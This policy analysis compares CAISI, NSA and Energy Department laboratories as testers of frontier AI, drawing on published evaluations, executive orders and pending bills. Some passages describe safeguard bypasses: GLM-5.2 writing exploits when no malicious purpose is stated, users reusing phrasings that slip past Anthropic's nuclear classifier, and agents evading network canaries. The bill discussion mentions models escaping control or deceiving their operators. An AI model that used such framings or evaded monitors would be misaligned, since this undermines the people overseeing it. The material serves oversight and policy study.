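CAISI's published reports give a better idea of its abilities. Three from 2026 cover Chinese models, so they show its methods but little about what it has found in unreleased American ones.

In April, CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model, on nine benchmarks in five fields, from cyber to mathematics. It chose the benchmarks before seeing the results and included some that the developer could not have trained on. CAISI (2026) combined the scores with a method borrowed from school examinations, which treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. Each model *i* has an ability θᵢ, each task *j* has a difficulty δⱼ, and the probability that the model solves the task is

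pᵢⱼ = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ)

where σ is the logistic function, which converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1. A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it.

On the resulting scale, each extra 200 points triples a model's odds of solving a given task. DeepSeek V4 scored 800, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 999 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260. GPT-5.5 should therefore solve about 93% of the tasks that DeepSeek V4 solves half the time. CAISI estimated that DeepSeek V4 was about eight months behind the frontier, whereas the benchmarks DeepSeek chose implied a lag of about two months.

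CAISI corrected the developer's account without secret information, which supports the claim that measurement is a distinct skill. It also reported that DeepSeek V4 cost less to run than the most comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks, an unwelcome finding for American industry. In 2025, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* had found that DeepSeek's earlier models were behind American models on both cost and performance.

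The evaluation is a much weaker guide to danger. Only one of the nine benchmarks covered cybersecurity, and none tested whether the model could help someone make a weapon. DeepSeek V4 scored 32% on the cybersecurity benchmark, against 71% for GPT-5.5, but CAISI estimated DeepSeek's score from a subset of the tasks. Evaluators would need intelligence about particular hacking groups to know whether a model at that level would let any of them do something new.

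The GLM-5.2 report covers both capability and safeguards. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working exploits, GLM-5.2 captured 21.4% of the available goals. GPT-5.5 captured 40.7%, Anthropic's Opus 4.8 captured 38.1%, and its Mythos Preview captured 57.2%. GLM-5.2 refused most of the 30 openly malicious requests CAISI sent it. But it refused none of 10 exploit-writing tasks that came without a malicious explanation, so an attacker could get help by not mentioning the attack.

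CAISI also found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions more often, and in more detail, than the American models it tested. The benchmark measured whether the model answered and how much relevant detail it gave, "not accuracy". A long answer full of errors could therefore score as more dangerous than a short, correct one. To judge the actual danger, CAISI would need biologists to check the answers and, probably, specialists with security clearances to assess whether the correct ones pose a risk.

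The report on Kimi K3 came out on 23 July, a week after the Chinese company Moonshot AI released the model. CAISI and the UK institute tested whether it could attack a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the most capable American models. It finished the attack in one attempt out of ten. It did worse at writing exploits. In tests on 41 flaws in the software that runs web code in the Chrome browser, it never gained the ability to run arbitrary code, while the best models did so on about 20 of them.

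NIST concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended networks without human help once someone had given it access. It also listed the ways in which the simulation was easier than a real attack: nobody was defending the network, the model was not penalized for setting off alarms, and the designers had made sure that a route to the end existed. NSA could help because it can compare the simulation with networks that foreign hackers have broken into. Without that comparison, the test shows that this kind of attack is possible but not how often it would work.

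### Whether CAISI knows enough about threats

These gaps support the objection that a standards agency doesn't know enough about attackers. Devin Lynch, a former official in the Office of the National Cyber Director, said "capability assessments are only as good as the threat models behind them". He wanted CAISI to publish what it was testing for, Cybersecurity Dive reported.

Supporters reply that CAISI can draw on other agencies' knowledge. When Microsoft praised the expertise of CAISI and its British counterpart, it also credited "the government agencies they work with". The Federation of American Scientists' proposal, according to IAPS's *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, would give CAISI+ its own highly secure computers and formal access to classified facilities at the Energy and Defense Departments.

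Borrowing experts works well when CAISI knows what to ask. For example, it could take the biology results for GLM-5.2 to a cleared specialist and ask which answers were dangerous. Borrowing works less well when CAISI's staff don't recognise that a result matters, as with the nuclear engineering hint that only a weapons scientist would notice. Threat experts would then have to help design the test and read the model's answers, which takes far more of their time than commenting on a finished report.

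### Whether CAISI can lead agencies it does not control

A taskforce chair can invite NSA to take part but can't order it to. Biden's memorandum partly solved this by requiring agencies to send CAISI their test results within 30 days. But Trump's replacement for it has no such rule, so CAISI now relies on the other agencies' willingness to cooperate.

The other agencies have a reason to cooperate, because CAISI has agreements with five developers and access to unreleased models. A laboratory that wants to test one of these models can avoid months of negotiation by working through TRAINS. But the incentive weakens if an agency can get models itself, and NSA was seeking access to all of them by August 2026.

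The blocking of Mythos and Fable also suggests that good tests don't guarantee influence. CAISI seems to have tested the model involved days before it went offline, and Fall reportedly briefed officials or received a briefing on its capabilities. According to Transformer, the outcome depended mainly on a struggle among the president's advisers and several business leaders, and CAISI's results seem to have had little effect. That account relies on incomplete reporting about a private decision, but if it is right, a lack of expertise was not the only problem.

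The administration has responded by giving the White House a larger role in running CAISI. Around April 2026, Lutnick invited two White House officials to help manage it: Michael Kratsios, director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. Three of CAISI's senior officials would also move to the White House and report to the two men, according to a report by The Information relayed in Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). A White House official blamed "coordination problems" with the Commerce Department.

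The move could let CAISI influence decisions about cyber risk again. NSA's director has to consult Cairncross before designating a covered model, and Cairncross could bring CAISI's results to that discussion. But this influence would depend on the White House, which would weaken the argument for a centre independent of politics.

### Putting the centre into law

CAISI exists because successive administrations have wanted it to. A commerce secretary could reorganise it again, as Lutnick did in 2025, and its leadership has been unstable, with one director lasting only days in April 2026. NSA's new testing role also depends on an executive order, but NSA would continue its other work if it lost that role. CAISI might not survive if it lost its own role.

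Congress could make the centre permanent, and members of both parties have proposed it.

| Proposal | Main terms for the centre | Last reported stage |
|---|---|---|
| Future of AI Innovation Act (S. 3952), 26 February 2026 | Formally establishes CAISI to develop voluntary standards and benchmarks with industry | Awaiting action in the Senate Commerce Committee, March 2026 |
| Discussion draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, 4 June 2026 | Establishes CAISI in law, with a director appointed by the commerce secretary; authorises $100 million a year for fiscal 2027–2029 | Open for comment before formal introduction, June 2026 |
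| H.R. 9363, sponsored by Obernolte | Establishes a "Center for AI Security and Innovation" within NIST; authorises $20 million a year for fiscal 2027–2032 | House Science Committee approved it unanimously on 25 June 2026 |

The Senate bill's sponsors are two Republicans, Todd Young and Marsha Blackburn, and two Democrats, Maria Cantwell and John Hickenlooper. An earlier version passed the same committee in 2024, according to MeriTalk. Senator Young's office (2026) presented the new version as consistent with Trump's AI Action Plan, which may help it win over Republicans who associate AI safety with Biden.

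The Obernolte–Trahan draft faces more obstacles because it combines the centre with a three-year block on state AI laws (Nextgov, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*, 2026), so a member who likes CAISI could still vote against the draft. H.R. 9363 deals with the centre separately and had advanced furthest by the end of June. It would give the commerce secretary 60 days after enactment to set up the centre (House Science Committee, bill text, 2026).

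The bill's sponsor, Obernolte, called its $20 million "insufficient" and proposed $100 million, but withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew the right figure, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). He also withdrew a proposal to lift the bill's cap on how many technical experts the centre could hire. The approved $20 million is only an authorisation, so Congress would have to provide the money in a separate spending bill.

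A law establishing the centre would protect it from a hostile commerce secretary, but would not by itself require NSA to share results or companies to hand over models. OpenAI's plan for mandatory evaluation would add the requirement for companies. However, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) noted that the plan lets a developer release its model if CAISI misses the deadline, so the requirement would depend on CAISI's ability to keep up. The institute added that, with only about five frontier developers, government testing could be faster and more independent than building a new industry of private assessors.

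## The case for the National Security Agency as lead evaluator

Supporters of NSA want the lead evaluator to be an agency that already knows how foreign hackers work. CAISI can measure whether a model writes a working exploit, but it has to ask someone else whether real attackers already had that skill. NSA can often answer from its own intelligence. In June 2026, Trump gave NSA's director the final say on covered models, so arguing for NSA now also means arguing to keep the current arrangement.

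### What NSA would bring to testing

NSA breaks into foreign networks to gather intelligence, and it helps defend American military networks against foreign agencies that do the same. Its staff learn from both jobs which steps of an intrusion usually fail. In CAISI's test of Kimi K3, for example, an NSA analyst could have estimated how soon a real defender would have noticed the attack. The analyst might also know of a hacking group that keeps failing at a step the model completed.

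Much of NSA's relevant knowledge comes from intercepted communications, and sharing it could expose the agency's sources. If NSA runs the test itself, staff who already have access to the information can design the task and read the results in an already secure building. CAISI would have to find cleared staff first, or work from a summary that leaves out the most useful details.

Secure buildings don't help much without computers that can run a frontier model. The Next Web reported that a shortage of advanced chips left spy agencies unable to fully install or test the latest AI tools on classified networks. The White House has approved a secret $9 billion request to buy the chips, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *White House approves $9B for spy agencies to catch up on AI* (2026).

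NSA can also act on what it learns. In early December 2026, after AI companies had disclosed discoveries that could weaken encryption, NSA sent an advisory to agencies that work with national security systems. It urged them to move to "post-quantum" encryption, which is designed to withstand quantum computers, and to isolate and monitor any system they couldn't fix immediately, CBS News reported. The advisory is evidence that NSA can turn a finding into defensive advice, but it doesn't show how well NSA tests models, because the companies made the discoveries themselves.

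Jim Himes, the top Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, said before Trump signed the June order that it would be "insane" for intelligence agencies not to have early access to models useful for hacking and cyberdefence. He also wanted a role for the Commerce Department, so he was arguing more for giving the NSA access than for putting it in charge.

In early May, the National Cyber Director's office went further and was discussing a plan for the Pentagon, NSA's parent department, to lead safety testing of AI that federal, state and local governments use, according to Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026). By then, spy agencies and the Commerce Department disagreed over who should test models. Plans for the June order suggested that the administration preferred the intelligence agencies, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Anticipated executive order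 could give NSA a role*.

### The AI Security Center's record

General Nakasone announced the AI Security Center in September 2023, and its public work since then has mostly been advice on protecting AI systems. In April 2024 it published guidance with CISA and allied governments on deploying AI securely, and in May 2025 it helped write guidance on protecting the data used to train and run AI.

Almost none of the centre's evaluation work is public. Biden's memorandum required it to develop classified cyber testing by February 2025, but NSA does not appear to have said publicly whether the centre did so, or to have published an evaluation of any named model. Outsiders can judge CAISI's methods from its reports on DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, and nothing comparable exists for NSA. The centre may be very good at this work, but its supporters have to argue from NSA's general expertise.

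The October 2026 guidance on AI agents, which the NSA centre wrote with CAISI and CISA, could give the centre better evidence about how models behave. It asks developers to report incidents and near-misses voluntarily to both CAISI and the centre, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. It also recommends limiting agents to an approved list of network connections and planting "canaries", which reveal when an agent has gone somewhere it shouldn't. If companies report, NSA would learn how agents get past such controls.

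NSA also has experience using AI. *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the agency's cybersecurity chief expects analysis that now takes days or weeks to be "much faster" with AI. DiMolfetta also cites New York Times reporting that NSA has been using versions of Anthropic's Mythos experimentally to test the defences of U.S. military networks and to see how well the model finds weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian networks. NSA probably learns more from that work about what Mythos can do against real systems than it would from any benchmark.

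### How the voluntary programme is meant to work

Under the June order, a developer can ask the government whether its model is covered. NSA's director uses the classified benchmark to decide. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government up to 30 days of access before any trusted partner gets it.

An earlier version of the order would have allowed 90 days. Trump rejected that version hours before he was due to sign it, saying he didn't want to get in the way of America's lead over China. Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* reported that David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, called the shorter period "a game changer" because developers could take part "without delaying new model releases". Developers would have been more likely to refuse a 90-day period, but NSA gets only a third of that time to examine a model that may be hard to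 understand.

The trusted partners are meant to find and repair weaknesses before attackers can use the same model. Anthropic had already done something similar on its own when it delayed publishing Mythos and gave a preview version to about 150 organizations involved in cyber defence. A head start is valuable because attackers can move quickly. An AI research agent found a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software, and a group of attackers was exploiting it within four days of its public disclosure, according to Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026).

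Choosing the partners is difficult because each one receives a powerful hacking tool before the public does. A water utility could use the model to check its own systems, but its security might be poor enough for someone to steal its access. A large software company would probably protect the model better, but it would gain an advantage over competitors who had to wait. The law firm Ropes & Gray warned that the selection could create a tiered system in which some companies regularly get the most capable models first.

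The government has published no criteria for choosing partners. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes that NIST, in consultation with NSA and CISA, write criteria based on what an organization does. Published criteria would give a rural hospital some idea of whether it could apply, without disclosing anything about the benchmark.

### What is known about the August framework

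On 3 August 2026, a White House official said the voluntary framework had been "complete by the deadline" of 1 August. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The official wouldn't say what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*.

White House staff went through it the next day with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft. Most of what outsiders know about its contents comes from people who spoke anonymously to reporters about that meeting, especially for Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

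| Question | What officials have said on the record | What unnamed sources told reporters |
|---|---|---|
| Which models does it cover? | NSA's director decides, using a classified threshold | Closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities that pose national security risks; neither term has a clear definition |
| Who reviews a model? | Not disclosed | Officials from various parts of the administration, with no single agency in charge |
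| How finished should the model be? | Not disclosed | As close to public release as possible |
| How will the government protect it? | The order calls for confidentiality, security and intellectual-property terms, which remain unpublished | High-security storage, detailed access logs and limits on employees' access |
| Who are the trusted partners? | Not disclosed | Unclear, including whether foreign governments can qualify |

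Accounts differ on how settled the plans were. The White House had called the framework complete, but Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, described the meeting as a review of "the current draft". Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, wrote that the companies present agreed to the arrangement, but Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) noted that the White House announced no agreements afterwards.

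If the sources are right that several officials will review each model, the NSA's leading role is weaker than the order suggests. Its director would still decide whether a model is covered, but others might run or interpret much of the testing. That could address some of the complaints about giving one agency too much power, but it could also leave developers unsure whose opinion matters.

Requesting nearly finished models also has drawbacks. The test results are more likely to still apply on release day, but the developer has little time to fix anything serious and may already have been using the model internally for months. Nolan took the reported limits on "employees" to mean that a developer's own staff would have less access during the review, which would partly address the danger from internal use. The original report doesn't specify whose employees, and the limits could just as well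 apply to government staff.

The White House had not published the framework by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

### Which developers have taken part

On 27 August, NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, told a conference in Maryland, "We want access to all the models". He said there were many conversations with industry, especially frontier model companies. He didn't name the companies, say which models NSA was using, or say whether any developer had given it an unreleased one.

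As DiMolfetta pointed out, "access" could mean several things. NSA could pay to use a model on a company's servers, run a copy inside a government facility, or test it before release. Only pre-release testing would involve the new programme, and Kosiba did not say that the programme was fully running.

As of early December 2026, no developer appears to have publicly confirmed giving NSA a model through the framework. Several had worked with the government before the framework existed. In June, the administration used export controls to block Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, then worked with the company to strengthen the models' security. The administration also worked closely with OpenAI before the release of GPT-5.6 on 9 July, and Google said on 21 July that it had given the government early access to its 3.5 Flash Cyber model. These cases show that leading developers will cooperate on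 individual releases, sometimes under pressure.

On 3 December, officials met SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic, which had signed a separate White House accord on AI. The companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the month and to have an independent board committee review their compliance, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). These commitments concern the companies' own controls. Signing the accord is not evidence that a company joined NSA's programme, because a company could keep all of these commitments without giving NSA a model.

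### A benchmark that developers cannot see

Christopher Koopman, who runs the Abundance Institute think tank, objected that developers can decline the programme but "can't decline the label". He wrote that the NSA decides through "a classified benchmark you can't see or contest".

He is right, although NSA will usually need a developer's help to test a model before release. After release, it can test the public version like anyone else. The order attaches no legal duty to the label, but customers might be wary of a labelled model. Officials might also treat the label as a reason for export controls, and the developer would struggle to argue that NSA had made a mistake. Ropes & Gray expects that voluntary frameworks with many participants will tend to become the standard for judging everyone. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, another think tank, called the result a "de facto licensing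 regime".

It makes sense to keep the test questions secret because models could train on published ones, and foreign intelligence services would learn which hacking skills NSA considers most dangerous. The order lets officials share assessments with developers "as appropriate". NSA could therefore tell a company its score and describe the kind of task that caused concern without handing over the questions, though nobody outside the programme knows whether it will.

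Hiding the framework itself is harder to justify. The order classified the benchmark but not the framework, and the rules on how long a review lasts or how to appeal reveal nothing about hacking. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations wrote that "we can't have secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. Representative Lori Trahan went further, saying oversight of AI "belongs in a civilian agency, where it can be seen and questioned".

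Trahan may be asking for more than this problem requires. NSA could publish its procedures and keep the test itself secret. A civilian agency that used NSA's intelligence would also have to keep some tests secret. The Federation of American Scientists would leave the final decision with government agencies but have outside assessors check the work, because no independent expert can currently catch an error.

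### Trade secrets and the limits of cyber expertise

Developers also worry about handing over a product worth billions of dollars. A leak during the 30 days could give a competitor the model itself or details of an unannounced launch. The reported storage rules and access logs would help, and NSA has long experience guarding secrets. Ropes & Gray advised companies to examine the terms carefully before joining, and added that foreign developers might face objections at home to giving a model to an American spy agency.

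A company may fear what the government will do with its model more than it fears theft. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to relax limits on certain military uses, and the two sides went to court. NSA got exceptions that let it keep using Anthropic's models. A developer with similar limits might fear that a copy supplied for testing would be used in operations. The order says the access terms should cover "use", so the framework may rule this out, but developers would want that promise in writing. Kosiba said that people at NSA would "double-, triple-check" that its use of AI was legal, but a legal use could still violate a company's conditions.

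NSA's expertise is also limited to cyber. Experience breaking into networks doesn't help an analyst judge whether a model's instructions for growing a virus would work. CAISI was Scale AI's government partner for the DualChem chemistry benchmark.

NSA's supporters can reply that, under the order, the agency judges only cyber capabilities, which is a good answer as long as the programme stays within those limits. But the reported definition of a covered model refers to "national security risks", which could easily include biological weapons. If officials read it that way, NSA's director would be deciding questions about biology on other people's advice, much as CAISI does now.

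### An agency that also exploits software flaws

NSA's conflict of interest is a more serious problem. It wants the software Americans use to be secure, but it also needs flaws in software to spy on foreign targets, who often use the same products. If NSA tests AI models by having them hunt for flaws, it will learn of new ones and could keep some secret for its own use.

AI makes the temptation stronger. Google's threat intelligence researchers found that half of the flaws they judged AI had probably discovered allow an attacker to run code remotely on someone else's machine, compared with 26% of other flaws. Help Net Security reported that the researchers attributed much of this difference to where people point their AI tools, such as at infrastructure and sensitive parts of systems. A spy agency would use AI to look for flaws in the same kinds of targets.

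Any flaw that NSA keeps secret is likely to stay useful for less time. Once several companies and foreign governments have similar models, someone else may find the flaw within weeks and either fix it or attack with it. *AI Could Shrink the Supply of Exploits Governments Rely On* (Ofonagoro, 2026) describes how faster discovery could reduce the stock of flaws that government hackers depend on. That weakens the case for keeping a flaw secret, because Americans stay exposed to preserve an advantage that may soon disappear. But it could also make NSA more protective of the few flaws that still work.

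Early access poses a related risk. A lower threshold would give NSA more models before their release, which would suit an agency that wants to use them in its own operations. No public evidence shows that NSA has set the threshold with this in mind, but outsiders cannot check because the threshold is classified.

### How the government decides whether to keep a flaw

Officials weigh these interests in the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, under a charter the White House published in November 2017. An agency that learns of a flaw that is new and not publicly known submits it and recommends disclosing it or keeping it secret. NSA runs the secretariat, which has one business day to notify the other agencies. Those agencies then have five business days to agree or object.

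If agencies can't agree on whether to disclose a software flaw, the decision goes to a board with members from ten departments and agencies, including Defense, Homeland Security, Commerce, Energy and the CIA. The board considers how widely people use the product, how much damage an attack could do, how likely others are to find the flaw, and how useful the flaw is for intelligence, along with the effect on American companies and relations with allies. The board votes if it can't reach consensus, and an agency that loses can take the dispute to the National Security Council. If the decision is to disclose, the government tries to tell the software's maker within seven business days. Each year, the board reconsiders the flaws it has kept secret.

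The charter predates today's models, but its rules don't depend on how an agency finds a flaw. If an NSA analyst finds one by running Mythos, the NSA should submit it like any other. A developer that finds a flaw with its own model can report it directly to the software's maker, because the charter applies only to the government.

Flaws that companies report to Gold Eagle, the clearinghouse created under the June order, are supposed to be disclosed. Treasury, CISA and the Defense Department manage Gold Eagle, which passes flaws to software makers through a platform at Carnegie Mellon University, according to Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*. The charter exempts flaws that researchers intend to disclose quickly, so flaws reported to Gold Eagle may never reach the board. But NSA is part of the Defense Department, and public descriptions of Gold Eagle don't make clear whether NSA could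 use a reported flaw while the software maker is still preparing a fix.

The hardest case is a flaw that NSA discovers while testing an unreleased model under a confidentiality agreement. Under an exception in the 2017 charter, if an agreement with a partner restricts disclosure, NSA records the flaw internally and reports it to the board's chair, and the other agencies don't get their usual chance to object. The framework's confidentiality terms could trigger this exception by accident, even if the developer would have gladly let NSA warn the software's maker. A sentence in each agreement allowing either side to report flaws would prevent that. The terms are secret, so outsiders don't know whether they include such a sentence.

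Even where the process clearly applies, it may not keep up. Agencies consider flaws one at a time, while Gold Eagle is preparing to handle hundreds of thousands of cases, CISA's Jay Gazlay said in MeriTalk's *CISA Official*. He thinks most flaws "can be safely ignored", which suggests that agencies could reserve the full process for the few that matter. But sorting them isn't easy. Gazlay's team used a frontier model to turn a fairly minor flaw, which could only disrupt a service, into one that let an attacker run code remotely. Daniel (2026) argues in *After the Flood* that the government must change how it decides which flaws to keep for offensive operations, because AI will discover so many.

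## The case for the Energy Department and its laboratories

Most of the people who can tell a good nuclear bomb design from a bad one work for the Energy Department, in NNSA and at the three laboratories that design American warheads (Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia). NSA analysts can judge software exploits but don't have this expertise. The modest case for the department is that it should lead on nuclear risks, as Biden had ordered. Two senators want it to do much more, testing the most powerful AI models for every serious danger, with developers unable to refuse.

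### What the laboratories know

To find out whether a model has revealed a weapons secret, someone has to compare its answer with the secret. Much of the information needed to get from textbook physics to a working nuclear weapon is Restricted Data, and the Energy Department controls access to it. The Pentagon knows a good deal about the weapons it operates, but Energy's laboratories design them, so their scientists are best placed to judge a model's advice on any step in developing one. CAISI could hire nuclear physicists, but without access to Restricted Data they could check the model's answers against little more than textbook physics.

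The laboratories have also spent decades working out, from incomplete evidence, what is holding back foreign weapons programmes. Estimating how much an AI model would help such a programme is nearly the same task. Livermore's Global Security Directorate, for example, tracks the spread of nuclear weapons, according to *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs’ AI Partnerships*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank.

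The laboratories also have the advantage of large computers. While spy agencies have lacked the chips to install AI tools on classified networks, Los Alamos runs OpenAI's reasoning models on its Venado supercomputer for national security research, CSIS noted. A laboratory that already has a company's model on its own machine for research has overcome one practical obstacle to testing it in secret.

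Jill Hruby, who ran the National Nuclear Security Administration under Biden, told the Department of Energy in 2024 that it was "unique among federal agencies" in how it merges "science and national security missions". Her claim is more convincing for nuclear weapons than for hacking.

### How NNSA tested Claude

NNSA's work with Anthropic is the best public example of what the department can do. It began in April 2024, six months before Biden's memorandum ordered NNSA to do any testing. NNSA's staff started with Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet and looked for ways to misuse it, including to develop a weapon. They later tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in a pilot project due to run until February 2025, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). Anthropic drew on its existing partnership with Amazon's cloud business, and believed this was the first use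 of a frontier model in a top secret environment.

Both models were already on sale when NNSA began testing them, so the results came too late to affect their original release. Neither NNSA nor Anthropic appears to have said publicly how much Claude helped the experts. That is the result other evaluators would most want to see, and it is probably classified.

In August 2025, Anthropic announced that it had worked with NNSA and the laboratories to build a *classifier*, an AI system that sorts text into categories. It flags conversations that seem to be about developing nuclear weapons, much as an email filter flags spam.

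NNSA contributed a list of indicators that separate worrying conversations from ordinary ones about nuclear power, medicine or policy. It based the list on about a year of red-teaming and kept it at a classification level that Anthropic's staff could read. They turned the list into a classifier and needed conversations to test it on, but NNSA couldn't share secrets and Anthropic had to protect its users' data.

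To solve this problem, Anthropic used example prompts from NNSA to generate more than 300 artificial ones, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. It ran these through the classifier and sent the results to NNSA, whose staff checked the labels. Anthropic then made changes, and the two repeated the process.

### How good the classifier is

Anthropic reported that in preliminary testing the classifier flagged 94.8% of the prompts about nuclear weapons and none of the harmless ones. It labelled 96.2% of all the prompts correctly.

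Together, these figures reveal the mix of prompts in the test. Every mistake was a missed weapons prompt, so the 3.8% of all prompts that the classifier got wrong are the same prompts as the 5.2% of weapons prompts that it missed. The share of weapons prompts in the test was therefore

3.8 ÷ 5.2 ≈ 73%

If the test had about 300 prompts, only about 80 of them were harmless. Real traffic is very different, because hardly anyone asks a chatbot about nuclear weapons.

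A perfect score on 80 harmless prompts is encouraging but weak evidence. A classifier that wrongly flagged one harmless conversation in 100 would still have about a 45% chance of making no mistakes on 80. Even a much lower error rate could cause trouble if real attempts to get help with a weapon are rare. If the classifier wrongly flagged one harmless conversation in 1,000, and one conversation in 100,000 was a real attempt, then in a million conversations it would catch nine or ten of the ten real attempts and raise about 1,000 false alarms.

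When Anthropic tried the classifier on a portion of Claude's real traffic, the classifier wrongly flagged some conversations about nuclear weapons prompted by events in the Middle East. A second tool, which summarises groups of flagged conversations and so has more context, identified them as harmless. The classifier also caught prompts from Anthropic's own red-teamers, who didn't know it was running. Anthropic said the classifier performed well on real conversations but gave no error rates for them.

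The weapons prompts the classifier missed are harder to judge, because their importance depends on whether the misses were random. Random misses would matter little, since someone designing a weapon needs many answers and the classifier would soon flag one of their questions. But the misses may not be random, because a user who finds a phrasing that gets past the classifier can keep using it.

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, has a background in nuclear safety and doubts that the classifier protects anything. She regards Anthropic's promise that Claude won't help build a bomb as security theatre. She argues that a model is only as good as its training data, so if Claude never saw nuclear secrets, the classifier has no secrets to guard. In *Anthropic Has a Plan*, Gault (2025) also considers whether the company's plan would work.

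Khlaaf is right that a filter can't show that a model was dangerous in the first place. But Claude might help a weapons programme without having seen any secrets, by combining public facts or finding an error in someone's calculation. NNSA's red-teaming is a way to find out. Her objection is a good reason for NNSA to publish its conclusion, even in one sentence.

Anthropic offered its approach to other developers through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and hoped they would build similar safeguards with NNSA. As of early December 2026, no other developer appears to have announced doing so. It is unclear whether NNSA's work with Anthropic continued after the company's dispute with the Pentagon.

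### What other laboratory tests measure

Much of the laboratories' other public testing concerns whether AI is reliable enough to use, for example in a power grid. In April 2026, Lawrence Livermore and the Energy Department's cybersecurity office introduced the Mjölnir AI Testbed. A utility considering a model to help run its grid can upload the model to the testbed and attack it.

Mjölnir measures how likely the model is to behave unsafely, leak sensitive data or get worse when something fails, according to Edwards (2026) in *CESER, Lawrence Livermore National Lab Unveil AI Cybersecurity Testbed*. FedScoop's *DOE launches AI testbed to evaluate models for energy operations* reports that users can compare several models and see which is the most robust and by how much. The test protects the utility's customers from a bad choice of model, but it doesn't measure whether the same model would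 help someone attack the utility.

Sandia is working on similar tests through its project Scaled Testing for AI Systems (STAISYS), which evaluates AI in simulated energy infrastructure, according to Executive Gov's *DOE Advances AI Cybersecurity for Critical Infrastructure*. The project supports a wider Energy Department programme that also studies how to protect the grid from attackers who use AI. That research concerns danger to the public, but the programme's best-publicised result is a defensive Sandia tool, which the department said detected and located cyber threats with 95% accuracy.

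Oak Ridge National Laboratory's Center for AI Security Research (CAISER) works on more than energy, and its partners include the Department of Homeland Security, the Air Force Research Laboratory and the Pentagon's research agency DARPA. CAISER's staff use a tool called Lantern to study attacks on AI models, and planned a second tool, Photon, to evaluate large numbers of models. Its director, Edmon Begoli, said in GovCIO Media & Research's *DOE Accelerates AI Research to Defend Critical Infrastructure* that people take months to do such an assessment, while an agency might want to deploy a model within a month. Assessments that fast would also fit the 30-day window in the June order. But CAISER mainly looks for weaknesses in AI that agencies and infrastructure operators want to use, so its work is more like Mjölnir's than like NNSA's tests of Claude.

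Biology poses a more immediate danger to the public. In July 2024, OpenAI and Los Alamos announced a study of whether the model GPT-4o could help people with routine laboratory procedures such as growing cells. The chosen procedures were harmless, as is usual in such "uplift" studies. The announcement described only a plan, but it suggests that a weapons laboratory can bring an AI company and biologists together for a test that neither could easily run alone.

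### The bill that would put testing in Energy

Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Senate, 2025) on 29 September 2025. The bill would give the energy secretary 90 days after enactment to set up an Advanced Artificial Intelligence Evaluation Program. Developers would have to take part if they used more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model, which is about four months' work for 10,000 chips that each perform a million billion operations a second.

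If the secretary asked, a developer would have to hand over the model's code, training data and *weights* (the numbers a model learns in training), along with details of how it trained the model. A developer that refused could not sell or release the model, including as an open-weight release. The fine would be at least $1 million for each day of the violation, with no upper limit.

These harsh penalties apply only to companies that fail to cooperate. A company that took part and supplied everything required could still release a model that did badly in the tests. The department would send the company a formal report on the risks it found, but the bill gives the department no power to act on them. The bill also sets no deadline for finishing a test, so a slow evaluation might hold up a release, depending on how officials interpreted "participate".

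The programme would offer classified tests, with red teams as skilled as sophisticated attackers, and arrange independent assessments where feasible. Within 360 days of enactment, the secretary would have to recommend to Congress a permanent system of federal oversight, and update the recommendation every year. The programme would also develop options, including nationalisation, for dealing with *artificial superintelligence*, which the bill defines partly as AI that matches or exceeds humans at most tasks. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

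Under the senators' bill, testers would estimate the likelihood that a model would escape human control, deceive its operators, serve as a weapon for a foreign adversary or threaten critical infrastructure. They would also have to consider "significant erosion" of civil liberties, economic competition and healthy labour markets. The word "nuclear" does not appear in the bill. Nuclear weapons would presumably come under weaponisation, but the department's nuclear expertise, its best qualification for the job, would apply to only a small part of the testing. That expertise would give it no advantage over CAISI in assessing effects on labour markets, for example.

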